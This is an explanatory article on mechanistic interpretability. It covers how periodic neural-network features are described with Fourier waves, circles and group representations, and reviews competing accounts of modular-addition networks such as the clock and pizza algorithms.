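# Describing Neural Network Features in Mathematics When Words Fail

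## Features, names and the mathematics used to describe them

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or an image, into an output through layers of simple arithmetic. Training sets the weights, the numbers used in that arithmetic, without anyone specifying what each one is for. Interpretability is the field that tries to work this out after training. One of its basic units is the feature, a property of the input that the network represents internally.

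Many features have names. A language model may contain one that is strong whenever the text is about December, and "text about December" describes it well enough for most purposes. Other features are just as regular but have no name. A network that handles whole numbers may contain one whose strength depends on where the number n falls in a cycle of 5. It is highest at 0, 5 and 10, a little above zero at 1, 4, 6 and 9, and lowest at 2, 3, 7 and 8. English has no word for this pattern, but it can be described by the short expression cos(2πn/5), which gives 1, 0.31 and −0.81 for those three sets of numbers.

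### What counts as a feature

For each input, a layer of a network produces a list of numbers called its activations. Treating these numbers as coordinates places each input at a point in the activation space, which has one dimension for each number in the list. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, each layer adds its output to a running vector called the residual stream, where researchers often look for features.

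A feature may be a single coordinate of the space, which is one neuron. It may also be a direction that mixes many neurons, and its strength is then how far the point lies along that direction. Or it may be a manifold, a smooth curve or surface whose points represent the values of one concept. Single neurons often make poor features because many respond to several unrelated things. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed in small networks how this can happen. A network can store more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are nearly at right angles.

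Researchers do not agree on what "feature" covers. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists neurons, directions, entries in a learned dictionary of directions, and parts of a circuit. Elhage and colleagues considered defining features as properties that people can understand, but objected that AlphaFold, a program that predicts how proteins fold, might rely on some chemical structure that nobody understands at first. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), defines a concept as a reusable unit of information that need not have a natural human description, but reserves "feature" for concepts that people can interpret. Under this narrow usage, cos(2πn/5) becomes a feature only once someone finds the formula, which is odd because the network has not changed. The wider usage, in which a feature is any property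 the network represents, avoids this problem.

A circle needs two coordinates, so it could be counted as one feature or two. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) gives a test for such cases. A feature with several dimensions is reducible if one can rotate and shift its coordinates so that they split into two parts that either vary independently, as the latitude and longitude of places might, or are never active together, as with breeds of dog. A circle meets neither condition, because however one turns the axes, knowing one coordinate leaves at most two options for the other, and neither coordinate stays at zero while the other varies. It therefore counts as one feature with two dimensions.

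### How features get their labels

Researchers usually name a feature from the inputs that activate it. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) uses a method it attributes to Bricken and colleagues (2023). It takes the ten texts with the highest activation, marks the words where the activation peaks, and asks a language model to describe the feature in English. Later versions also test the description. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a language model receives texts from every level of activation, including none, and writes a label of at most 20 words. The model then receives the label and 50 texts and guesses the activation level of each. The label's score is the correlation between the guessed and true levels.

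This works fairly well for features like December. Even there, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) argue in *Semantic Regexes* that free-form labels can be vague and inconsistent, and they propose a small structured language instead. Its descriptions were as accurate as ordinary English ones, and were shorter and more consistent. A label also covers more cases than the examples it was based on, so *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) tests labels that refer to meaning by writing the same sentence in English, Russian, and both Serbian alphabets and checking whether the feature still fires.

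The recipe fails on periodic features for a different reason, which is that a list of the highest activations hides the regular rise and fall between them. Suppose a network takes the numbers 0 to 112 as input and one of its neurons follows cos(2π·14n/113), a wave that completes 14 cycles over the range and so repeats every 8.07 numbers. The seven inputs with the highest activation are 0, 8, 105, 16, 97, 24 and 89. Someone labelling from that list might write "multiples of 8" with exceptions for 89, 97 and 105, but that label wouldn't describe the numbers in between, where the activation changes smoothly.

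Barez and colleagues say that concepts that do not map neatly onto human categories are underexplored. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) proposes coining new words for them. A mathematical vocabulary for features that repeat has existed for about two centuries.

### Waves and spectra

As a point moves round a circle of radius 1, the cosine of its angle is its position along one axis and the sine is its position along the other. Both trace waves. A wave over the whole numbers n has the form cos(2πn/T + φ), where the period T is how much n must increase before the wave repeats, and the phase φ sets where in its cycle the wave starts.

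One wave alone does not determine the position on a cycle. On the cycle of 5, the numbers 1 and 4 have the same cosine, 0.31, but different sines, 0.95 and −0.95. A network that has to represent the position therefore needs both waves (or two copies of one wave with different phases). The cosine and sine plotted against each other trace a circle.

The discrete Fourier transform finds the waves in a list of numbers. Given the values f(0), f(1), …, f(p−1), it computes two sums for each whole number k, with n running from 0 to p−1:

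C(k) = Σ f(n)·cos(2πkn/p)

S(k) = Σ f(n)·sin(2πkn/p)

Textbooks usually combine C(k) and S(k) into one complex number, F(k) = Σ f(n)·e^(−2πikn/p), which equals C(k) − i·S(k). Each pair of sums measures how closely the list follows a wave that completes k cycles over the p numbers and so has period p/k. The power at k is C(k)² + S(k)², and the ratio of the two sums gives the phase. Adding up all the waves, each with its own strength and phase, rebuilds the list exactly. Each of these waves is a Fourier component of f.

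The discrete Fourier transform C(k) of cos(2πn/5) over the integers 0 to 9 is 5 at k = 2 and zero at every other frequency except k = 8, which mirrors C(2) for any real-valued function. The ten values therefore reduce to a single peak at period 10/2 = 5. Researchers call such a peak in the spectrum of activations a Fourier spike, and it is a sign that the feature may have a short formula. A feature that responds to only one value of n has no spike, because its power is the same at every k.

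### Circles, helices, tori and groups

Plotting the cosine against the sine gives a circle on which numbers one period apart land on the same point. Adding a third coordinate proportional to n stretches the circle into a helix. On a helix of period 10, 3 and 13 share an angle but sit at different heights. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, by Kantamneni and Tegmark, describes numbers inside three mid-sized language models this way, with several circles of different periods sharing one line. Two circles with different periods and no line give a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, where one angle goes round the ring and the other round the tube. For images, the waves must run across a surface. The best known is the Gabor function, a sine wave multiplied by a bell curve, which looks like a small patch of stripes at some angle.

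Angles on a circle can represent modular addition, in which sums start again after a fixed number p. On a 12-hour clock, p is 12 and each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 o'clock is at 270 degrees and 5 o'clock is at 150. Adding the angles gives 420 degrees, which is one full turn plus 60 degrees. That is 2 o'clock, five hours after nine.

A network has only coordinates, not angles it can add, so it would have to use the school formulas for the cosine and sine of a sum. Each hour's coordinates are how far up and how far right it lies from the clock's centre, so nine is at (0, −1) and five is at (−0.87, 0.5).

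- Up: cos(a+b) = cos a·cos b − sin a·sin b = 0·(−0.87) − (−1)·0.5 = 0.5
- Right: sin(a+b) = sin a·cos b + cos a·sin b = (−1)·(−0.87) + 0·0.5 = 0.87

On a clock dial, the hour 2 is at the point (0.5, 0.87). Four multiplications, an addition and a subtraction are enough to find the point for the sum of any two hours.

The turns of a clock hand form a group, a set of operations that can be combined and undone. Three hours forward and four hours forward make seven hours forward, and seven hours back cancels them. A representation of a group assigns a matrix to each operation so that multiplying the matrices matches combining the operations. It is irreducible (an irrep) if its matrices can't be split into smaller blocks that work separately. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, work through the twelve months, which shift round a cycle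 just as the hours do. The irreps are the Fourier waves, and each of them puts month m at (cos(2πkm/12), sin(2πkm/12)) for some whole number k. For anything that wraps around, then, "irrep" and "Fourier wave" mean the same thing. The term "irrep" is needed when order matters. Rotating a solid object about one axis and then another gives a different result from the reverse order, and groups like that need irreps with larger matrices.

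Equivariance is the related property that transforming the input changes the features in a fixed way. If a network represents n mod 5 as a point on a circle, adding 3 to n rotates that point by 216 degrees, wherever it started. Similarly, in an image network, rotating the picture shifts the response from one edge detector to another tuned to the new angle.

### Four claims about a description

The claim that a network represents the hour as a point on a circle could mean four things, and papers do not always specify which.

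**Readability** means that a quantity, such as the hour, can be recovered from the activations. The standard tool is a probe, a simple model trained to do this. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) shows, for numbers in language models, that a spike in the spectrum does not guarantee that a probe will succeed. A spike at period T guarantees that the average activations for different remainders modulo T differ, but individual activations may vary so much that no probe can tell the remainders apart. In the paper's comparison, an LSTM (an older type of network) had more power at period 10 than a transformer, but its remainders were about a hundred times less well separated.

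A mathematical description of a feature fits if the activations form the shape given, such as a circle rather than a bent line. Researchers judge fit by comparing shapes, so the result depends on which other shapes they tried.

**Use** is the claim that the network computes with the circle. Researchers test it by changing the activations and watching the output. Ablation removes the circle, patching swaps in the activations of another input, and steering pushes the point in a chosen direction. A shape can fit the activations without affecting the output. Engels and colleagues describe a case in which the numbers up to 100 formed a U-shape inside a language model, which the team that found it showed was not causal. A shape can also fit while the model computes the answer another way. The months often lie on a circle, but according to *a geometric calculator*, a write-up by the interpretability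 company Goodfire, the language model Llama 3.1 8B finds the month six months after August by turning August into 8, adding 6 to get 14, and turning that into February. Engels and colleagues had concluded that its close relative Llama 3 8B does use the circle of months, so the point is in dispute.

A description is **complete** if it leaves out nothing important. Barez and colleagues test this by replacing the activations with a reconstruction from the description and measuring how much of the network's performance remains. The score is 1 if no performance is lost and 0 if the reconstruction does no better than wiping out the activations. Completeness is the hardest claim to establish, because a circle that carries part of the answer can pass every test of whether the network uses it while a different mechanism carries the rest.

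Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, test a related set of criteria, but instead of completeness they test whether a shape belongs to the concept being studied or to a related one.

Methods differ in which of these four claims they can support. Surveys of neurons and activations can establish readability and fit in both vision networks and language models, and they scale to large models. Interventions can test use, and they also bear on completeness when the experimenter keeps the described part and removes everything else. Theorems about symmetric tasks and word statistics explain why training should produce a particular shape, which supports fit but does not show that a given network uses that shape. Reading a network's weights from input to output can support all four claims, but researchers have done this mainly for very small networks on tasks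 such as modular addition, and some of their exact accounts conflict. Proofs address completeness most directly, by deriving a guaranteed minimum accuracy from the description. A guarantee far below the network's actual accuracy suggests that the description has missed something.

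## Modular-addition networks read from their weights

The clearest case of researchers reading a network from input to output is a network that only does modular addition. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, then worked out its algorithm from the weights. Its features are waves over the integers, and its algorithm is the clock calculation from the previous section, done on several clocks at once.

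The network reads a, b and an equals sign, where a and b are whole numbers from 0 to 112. At the equals sign it gives a score, or logit, to each of the 113 possible answers. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, which depend only on the differences between scores. Inside the network, an embedding turns each number into a vector of 128 coordinates. Four attention heads then copy information from the positions of a and b to the equals sign, in proportions that each head computes. Finally, each of 512 neurons takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies ReLU, which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero.

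Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible input pairs and tested it on the rest. After about 1,400 epochs (passes through the training pairs), it had memorised those pairs but still failed on the others. Around epoch 10,000, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Power and colleagues had first reported this late and sudden generalisation, known as grokking, in 2022.

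### The algorithm step by step

Take a = 50 and b = 80. Their sum is 130, so the answer modulo 113 is 17.

The embedding stores each number as a point on each of several circles, one for each frequency k that the network uses. On the circle for k, the number a sits at the angle 2πka/113. For k = 14, consecutive numbers are 44.6 degrees apart, so, ignoring full turns, 50 is at 70.1 degrees and 80 is at 328.1 degrees. Their (cosine, sine) coordinates are (0.34, 0.94) and (0.85, −0.53).

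The attention heads and neurons then combine the two points with the same two formulas that added the hours on the clock:

- cos of the sum = 0.34·0.85 − 0.94·(−0.53) = 0.79
- sin of the sum = 0.94·0.85 + 0.34·(−0.53) = 0.62

This is the point at 38.2 degrees, which is where 17 sits on the same circle.

To score a possible answer c, the network uses the formula for the cosine of a difference. Writing w for 2πk/113, it is

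cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))·sin(wc)

For any given c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants, so the output weights can store them and this step is a weighted sum. The score is highest, at 1, when c = a + b modulo 113, which here is c = 17. For c = 18 it is cos(44.6°) = 0.71.

One frequency would in principle be enough, but the margin would be tiny. With k = 1, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbours score cos(3.19°) = 0.9985, a gap of only 0.0015. For softmax to make the right answer 1,000 times as probable as a neighbour, the two scores must differ by about 6.9, so the wave would need to be about 4,500 times taller. Training included weight decay, which shrinks the weights and so discourages such a tall wave.

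Other single frequencies have the same problem. The wave with k = 14 separates 17 from 18 easily, but it almost repeats every eight numbers, so c = 25 scores 0.998. Because 113 is prime, changing k only reorders the answers around the circle, and two wrong answers are always next to the correct one.

The network Nanda and colleagues examined adds up waves with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, which they call its key frequencies. The table shows what each wave contributes to the correct answer and to three wrong ones when all waves have equal strength.

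| Frequency k | c = 17 (correct) | c = 18 | c = 25 | c = 33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.712 | 0.998 | 0.994 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.367 | −0.990 | 0.962 |
| 41 | 1 | −0.651 | 0.819 | 0.341 |
| 42 | 1 | −0.692 | 0.986 | 0.945 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.969 | −0.418 | −0.651 |
| Sum | 5 | −1.97 | 1.40 | 2.59 |

All five waves peak together only at 17. The highest-scoring wrong answers, 33 and 1, are each 16 away from 17 and score 2.59. (Nanda and colleagues print −0.56 for one entry in that column, but the formula gives −0.651.) The gap is now 2.41, so each wave needs a height of only about 2.9 to give odds of 1,000 to 1. In the trained network, the waves with k = 42 and k = 52 are about one and a half times as strong as the others. This changes the sums but not the way the waves reinforce each other.

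The hard part for a network is the second step, which multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. Attention can do this because a head multiplies what it copies by its attention weight. In this network, each head's share of attention on a rather than b is a wave in a and b, and a formula with one frequency explains 98 to 99% of its variance. Two of the heads copy a wave of the same frequency as their attention (k = 35 for one, k = 52 for the other), so their outputs contain products of waves. The attention patterns of the other two heads cancel, and together these heads pass on all five waves unmultiplied. The products for k = 14, 41 and 42 must therefore come from the ReLU neurons.

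### Evidence from the weights and activations

Nanda and colleagues first took the Fourier transform of the embedding across the 113 numbers and found noticeable power at only six of the 56 possible frequencies. Later parts of the network use five of those six, and the weights from the neurons to the scores contain the same five. Ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, reproduce these weights with an error under 0.55% of their size.

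A sparse spectrum makes a Fourier algorithm likely but does not show how the network combines the waves. So they projected the neurons' activations onto the ten directions and checked whether each result was cos(w(a+b)) or sin(w(a+b)), as the algorithm requires. These waves explained between 93% and 98% of the variance in each direction. They then fitted the final scores with a sum of the five waves cos(w(a+b−c)), adjusting only the strength of each wave. With these five fitted strengths, the sum explains 95% of the variance in 1.4 million scores, one for every combination of a, b and c.

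For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula using the sines and cosines of a single frequency, with terms multiplied at most in pairs, explains over 85% of the variance. These neurons form groups by frequency. For example, the 44 neurons in the group for k = 14 affect the scores only through the sine and cosine for k = 14.

Nanda and colleagues then changed parts of the network and measured the loss, which is the average of −ln(probability given to the right answer). A perfect network has a loss of 0, and one that spreads its probability evenly over the 113 answers has a loss of 4.73.

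| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 neurons by their fitted formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the ten directions in the neurons' output | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the scores | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Replace the scores by the five fitted waves | 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Remove the ten directions from the neurons' output | 5.27 |

Removing any one of the key frequencies from the scores also raised the loss significantly, while removing any of the others did no harm.

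This is strong evidence that the network uses the waves. It is also fairly good evidence that the description is complete, because almost nothing else is needed for a right answer. Three of the replacements lowered the loss, which suggests that the description omits mostly noise, some of it probably left over from memorising.

The description is still an approximation. It ignores 79 neurons that the formulas fit poorly and a path that carries the attention output to the scores without passing through the neurons. Setting this path to zero raises the loss to 9.1 × 10⁻⁷, nearly four times its normal value. Nanda and colleagues considered this acceptable because accuracy did not change and the loss was still tiny. A later section covers proofs, which are a stricter test. Researchers have since found networks that contain the same waves but combine them with a different formula, so finding the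 waves is not enough to identify the algorithm a network runs.

### A solution written by hand

ReLU neurons do not multiply waves according to a simple formula, which makes the middle of the transformer hard to write down exactly. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, studied a simpler network in which each neuron squares its input. The network has one hidden layer and no attention, and the modulus p need not be prime. Squaring a sum produces the required product as the 2xy term in (x + y)² = x² + 2xy + y².

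In Gromov's solution each neuron has one frequency k. Its input weight for the first number n is cos(2πkn/p + φ₁), and for the second number m it is cos(2πkm/p + φ₂). If A and B stand for these two angles, the neuron outputs

(cos A + cos B)² = 1 + ½cos 2A + ½cos 2B + cos(A+B) + cos(A−B)

Of these terms, only cos(A+B) depends on the sum n + m. The neuron's output weight for each answer q is a third wave, cos(2πkq/p + φ₃). Multiplying the two gives ½cos(2πk(n+m−q)/p + φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃) plus another wave that is not useful.

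If φ₃ = φ₁ + φ₂, the phases in this expression cancel, and every neuron contributes a wave that peaks at the right answer. The other terms keep a phase that differs from neuron to neuron, so if φ₁ and φ₂ are random, these terms roughly cancel when summed over enough neurons. Gromov's solution also uses every frequency instead of five. For p = 113, the 56 distinct waves add up to 56 at the right answer and to exactly −0.5 at every wrong one.

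Gromov then trained networks of this kind and found weights close to those the formula gives. The weights were periodic, and φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃ clustered around zero. Trained networks reached perfect accuracy with fewer neurons than the formula needs, because training adjusts the phases to cancel better than random ones. In Gromov's experiments, the same weights also worked with ReLU neurons if the network was wide enough, but the paper does not prove this.

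The formula covers any task of the form f₁(n) + f₂(m) modulo p, such as n² + m². A network can also learn multiplication modulo p, but Gromov found no formula for its weights. Accuracy on unseen pairs never rose above 1% for n³ + nm² + m.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, studied networks that use the same input weights for both numbers, as happens when the two share an embedding. They trained a network of 512 ReLU neurons with p = 23. Each neuron again had a single frequency, and its output phase was twice its input phase, which is Gromov's condition with φ₁ = φ₂.

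With shared weights, however, the phase of the ½cos 2A term cancels too, so the network also gives a high score to twice the first number and, by the same argument, to twice the second. He et al. prove, for neurons that square their input, that these false peaks are half as tall as the true one. For 5 + 9, in a common unit, the right answer, 14, still scores highest at 10.5, while 10 and 18 each score 4.75 and every other answer scores −1.

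They also replaced ReLU in the trained network with other functions, without retraining. With |x|, x² or x⁴, the network still answered every question correctly, but with x or x³ its accuracy fell to about 4%, no better than guessing among 23 answers. The first three functions give the same value for x and −x. ReLU can be written as half of x plus half of |x|, and the network's correct answers depend on the |x| term.

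### Other networks trained on the same task

The key frequencies vary between training runs. When Nanda and colleagues repeated their run from four other random starting points, each network used three or four key frequencies, such as 2, 9, 19 and 31 in one run and 40, 44 and 53 in another. Removing the key frequencies raised the loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁷ to between 6.5 and 11, and removing all the others lowered it to about 6 × 10⁻⁸. Two-layer networks and networks trained on addition modulo 53 and 109 gave similar results.

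The waves fit some networks less closely. One network trained on 80% of the pairs used only two key frequencies, and the waves explained 64% of the variance in its scores. Networks trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, had much less sparse spectra. At the lowest dropout rate, the waves explained 71% to 74% of the variance, although accuracy was still about 99.6%.

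A recurrent network reads its input one symbol at a time and updates a single hidden vector, so it has no attention heads to do the multiplying. In *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks*, Rangamani (2025) trained one with a hidden vector of 256 numbers on addition modulo 113. The same six frequencies, 6, 15, 20, 29, 47 and 54, appeared in the embedding, the hidden vector and the output weights. The embedding and output weights needed only 12 of 256 dimensions, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. The final hidden vector matched combinations of cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)) with relative errors between 0.3% and 1.7%.

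Rangamani also removed the frequencies from the output weights. Removing any single one left accuracy at 99.4% or more. When they were removed one after another, accuracy was 100% with two gone, 87.3% with three, 28.3% with four, 6.2% with five and 0.885%, or one in 113, with all six. This is expected if the waves reinforce each other, since a network with six can lose one or two before the gap between the right answer and the nearest wrong one gets too small. The study shows which waves the hidden vector contains, but it explains less well how the recurrent step multiplies them, because Rangamani found no clear match between single weight components and single frequencies in the other layers.

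So the same features appear in transformers, recurrent networks and plain two-layer networks. This doesn't show that large models add numbers in the same way, because several things about the toy task make the method possible:

- A researcher can run every possible input.
- All the neurons serve one task, so nothing else is mixed into the activations.
- The task has a known symmetry, which suggests looking for Fourier waves in the first place.

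A large language model has none of these advantages. Nanda and colleagues say their analysis took a lot of manual work and that larger models use more and bigger circuits for much harder tasks. A large model may also solve a modular problem differently, as in Goodfire's account of how Llama 3.1 8B adds months.

### How the waves form during training

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the final algorithm, they used two measures to find when it had appeared during training. The restricted loss keeps only the key frequencies in the scores, so it falls once the Fourier algorithm starts to work. The excluded loss, measured on the training pairs, removes only the key frequencies. A memorised list of answers is spread over all the frequencies and survives this removal, so a low excluded loss is a sign of memorising.

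Training had three phases:

- **Memorisation, up to epoch 1,400.** The loss on the training pairs and the excluded loss both fell, while the restricted loss stayed high.
- **Circuit formation, from 1,400 to 9,400.** The losses on training and test pairs hardly moved, but the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall, which means that the Fourier algorithm was gradually replacing the memorised answers.
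- **Cleanup, from 9,400 to 14,000.** Weight decay removed what was left of the memorised answers, and the test loss suddenly dropped.

The jump in test accuracy therefore came after the network had built the algorithm. But both measures require knowing the finished network's key frequencies, and Nanda and colleagues say they cannot predict when the jump will happen.

In their experiments, no network grokked without weight decay or some other form of regularisation, meaning a constraint on the network during training. Gromov's networks grokked without any, using plain gradient descent and a squared-error loss, so regularisation isn't always necessary, though it did make grokking happen sooner and with less training data. Gromov also measured how concentrated each neuron's weights are on a few frequencies. This concentration rose from the start of training, rose much faster around the jump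 in accuracy, and kept rising after the network reached 100% accuracy on unseen pairs. It levelled off below the value for the handwritten solution, so some noise remained at the end.

In the circuit-formation phase the training loss was already close to zero, but a loss can also level off well above zero. In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (October 2026), Kumar and Sankaranarayanan asked whether features can keep changing in that case. They measure this with what they call the Fourier fraction. For each neuron, they record its activation for every pair (a, b) and subtract the neuron's average. They then replace each value with the average over all pairs that have the same sum modulo p, which keeps only the part that depends on a + b. The Fourier fraction is the sum of squares of these averages divided by the sum of squares of the values they replaced, with both sums taken over all neurons.

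The fraction is 1 if every neuron depends only on a + b, and 0 if no neuron depends on it at all. A network can solve the task perfectly even when the fraction is well below 1. In Gromov's expansion, the waves cos(A+B) and cos(A−B) have strength 1 and the other two have strength ½, so their squares are 1, 1, ¼ and ¼. Only cos(A+B) depends on the sum, so the fraction is 1/2.5 = 0.4.

Kumar and Sankaranarayanan trained 20 one-hidden-layer networks on addition modulo 31. Before starting the runs, they chose to examine updates 4,500 to 12,000. Over those updates, the training loss stayed near 1.5, varying by less than 8% in every run, and the networks got every training pair right. The Fourier fraction still rose from about 0.02 to 0.12, and accuracy on unseen pairs rose from zero to between 92% and 98%.

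They also fitted a new output layer to the hidden activations at several points in training, using only the training pairs. This layer reached 90% accuracy on unseen pairs at update 6,500, at least 3,000 updates before the network's own output layer did. The hidden features were therefore good enough to generalise from well before the network itself generalised.

Kumar and Sankaranarayanan set up these networks to make such behaviour possible. The training method moves the weights by a fixed distance at every update, however small the gradient is, so the weights keep moving even when the loss is flat. The researchers also chose the settings by searching on earlier runs. For larger primes (47, 61 and 101), they tuned the settings separately, but none of their one-hidden-layer runs met their criterion for the effect, and the networks still got some training pairs wrong.

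They also trained a one-layer transformer, with a layout much like Nanda and colleagues', on addition modulo 113. All ten runs stayed correct on the training pairs while the training loss rose and accuracy on unseen pairs approached 100%. Over the same period, the Fourier fraction of the vector that feeds the output layer rose by about 0.8. The rise in loss depended on a score multiplier that they had designed to shrink slowly during training. When they held the multiplier fixed, the loss fell as accuracy rose, and none of the nine runs met their criterion.

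## Competing exact descriptions of the same networks

Networks that do one small algebraic task take little compute to train, so a second team can retrain them, or download and reanalyze them. Several teams have done this since 2023, and they often arrived at a different mathematical description from the published one, even where the published one fit the data well. Comparing the descriptions shows which observations can distinguish two formulas and which would be the same under both.

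### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) use the name "clock algorithm" for the calculation that Nanda and colleagues found in their transformer. They also found another method in networks of nearly the same design. They trained two one-layer transformers on addition modulo 59. Model B had ordinary attention. In Model A, they fixed the attention to always copy a and b in equal amounts, which stops the attention heads from multiplying waves. Both models placed the numbers on circles in their embeddings.

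Model A's method, the pizza algorithm, uses the point halfway between the two numbers. For 9 + 5 on the clock face, the midpoint of (0, −1) and (−0.87, 0.5) is (−0.43, −0.25), which is halfway from the centre to 7 o'clock. Every pair of hours that adds up to 2 has its midpoint on the line from 1 o'clock through the centre to 7 o'clock. Each possible answer has its own line, and the lines divide the clock face into slices.

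A network can find the line without multiplying anything by using the approximation |cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t. At the midpoint, this gives 0.43 − 0.25 = 0.18 for the cosine of the answer. The same formula with the axes turned 45 degrees gives 0.35 for the sine. The point (0.18, 0.35) is at 63 degrees, close to the 60 degrees of 2 o'clock. Two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

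With w = 2πk/p as before, the two algorithms give these scores to a possible answer c:

- Clock: cos(w(a+b−c))
- Pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. If a and b are directly opposite each other on the circle, the midpoint is at the centre and gives no information about the answer. A pizza network therefore needs several circles, so that numbers opposite each other on one are close together on another. Model A's accuracy was 32.8% when Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of its embedding, and 91.4% when they kept three.

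They used three measurements to tell the algorithms apart:

- **Gradients.** In the pizza algorithm the score depends only on the sum of the two embeddings, so a small change to either one has the same effect. In the clock algorithm the effect of changing one embedding depends on the other. The average cosine similarity between the two gradients was 99.4% in Model A and 33.4% in Model B.
- **Dependence on a − b.** Zhong and colleagues measured how much the right answer's score varies among pairs with the same difference, relative to its variation over all pairs. A value near 0 means that a − b largely determines the score, as in the pizza formula. Model A had 0.17 and Model B had 0.85.
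- **Fit to the scores.** With one circle kept, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in Model A's scores, and the clock formula explained about 75%.

The clock formula was wrong for Model A but still explained 75% of the variance. If nobody had thought of the pizza formula, researchers might have mistaken the model for a noisy clock. The gradients were better evidence because the clock formula's prediction about them was clearly false.

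Zhong and colleagues also trained transformers with attention set at strengths between those of the two models. The networks switched from pizza to clock as attention grew stronger, and wider networks switched later. Some may have used both methods on different circles. The two descriptions don't cover every network. By a strict criterion, only 34% of the one-layer transformers and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers had circular embeddings. Others had embeddings that formed lines or three-dimensional curves, and Zhong and colleagues left those networks' algorithms for later work.

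### One algorithm or two

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that the clock and the pizza are the same algorithm. They start from the input that each neuron receives before ReLU, which they take to be one wave in a plus one wave in b:

cos(wa + φ₁) + cos(wb + φ₂)

They prove that if φ₁ = φ₂ in every neuron, the inputs to all neurons of one frequency depend on only two numbers, cos wa + cos wb and sin wa + sin wb. These are twice the coordinates of the pizza midpoint, and the pairs (a, b) fill a disc. If the two phases vary independently, the inputs depend on four numbers, the cosine and sine of each angle, and the pairs lie on a torus. Adding the two cosines and adding the two sines maps the torus onto the disc, so the pizza is a special case of the torus.

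They then downloaded a pizza model and a clock model that Zhong and colleagues had released. In both, two directions accounted for over 99% of the variance in the inputs to a group of neurons sharing one frequency, and the points formed a disc. They also trained hundreds of networks and recorded which pair (a, b) activated each neuron most. With either kind of attention, these pairs lay close to the line a = b, as expected if the phases are equal. The distributions of pairs for the two kinds of attention were 0.02 to 0.03 apart, on a statistical distance that is 0 for identical distributions. Both were 0.17 to 0.21 from the distribution for a network without attention that receives a and b side by side. In that network, the points formed a torus.

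Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock does not occur naturally. Their theorem cannot establish this, because it assumes that a neuron's input is a sum of waves, and neurons in a clock would receive products of waves. The evidence against the clock is therefore that sums fit the neurons' inputs very well. But with ordinary attention, a few neurons also receive a wave in a + b, which attention can only produce by multiplying. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues describe this effect as weak. Nanda and colleagues' transformer also mixed sums and products, since its attention multiplied only some of the waves.

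The gradient test still separates the two designs. When Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recomputed it over all combinations of a, b and c, the designs were 0.78 apart on the same kind of statistical distance, compared with 0.21 for the dependence on a − b. The paper describes the designs as very close on every metric, which is hard to reconcile with 0.78, although it is right that neither test sorts every network correctly.

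The measurements may disagree because they measure different things. A gradient depends on how the score would change for embeddings that don't correspond to any number, so two networks can agree on all 3,481 input pairs and still have different gradients. On the inputs that occur, the neurons in both designs receive nearly the same disc. The designs could therefore count as one algorithm if "algorithm" covers only the values computed, but might not if it also covers the operations that produce them. The two teams have not settled this.

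*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), by several of the same researchers, gives a more general description using cosets. A coset is a shifted copy of a subgroup, which is a smaller group inside a larger one. On the clock face, the hours 0, 4 and 8 form a subgroup, and 1, 5 and 9 are one of its cosets. Because 59 is prime, addition modulo 59 has no subgroups of this kind, but a wave can approximate one. In a pizza model that Zhong and colleagues released, one group of neurons had frequency 15 and therefore a period of 59/15, or about 3.93, so a neuron that was strongly active at a was also strongly active at a ± 4.

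Each group of neurons thus gives an approximate remainder, in this case modulo 4. Several remainders together identify the answer, much as in the Chinese remainder theorem, where a number's remainders modulo 3, 5 and 7 determine it up to multiples of 105. The paper found the same pattern in a clock model. But any neuron that follows a wave with a short period will show this pattern, so it does not distinguish the clock from the pizza.

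### Cosines or square waves

Gromov's handwritten solution for modular addition gives every neuron input weights that follow a cosine. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (Swaroop, 2026) reports a different shape in networks with one hidden layer of 256 ReLU neurons that learned addition modulo 97. Across the 97 numbers, most neurons' input weights were close to a square wave, jumping between a high and a low level with intermediate values only near the jumps. The output phases still followed Gromov's rule, φ₃ = φ₁ + φ₂, almost exactly.

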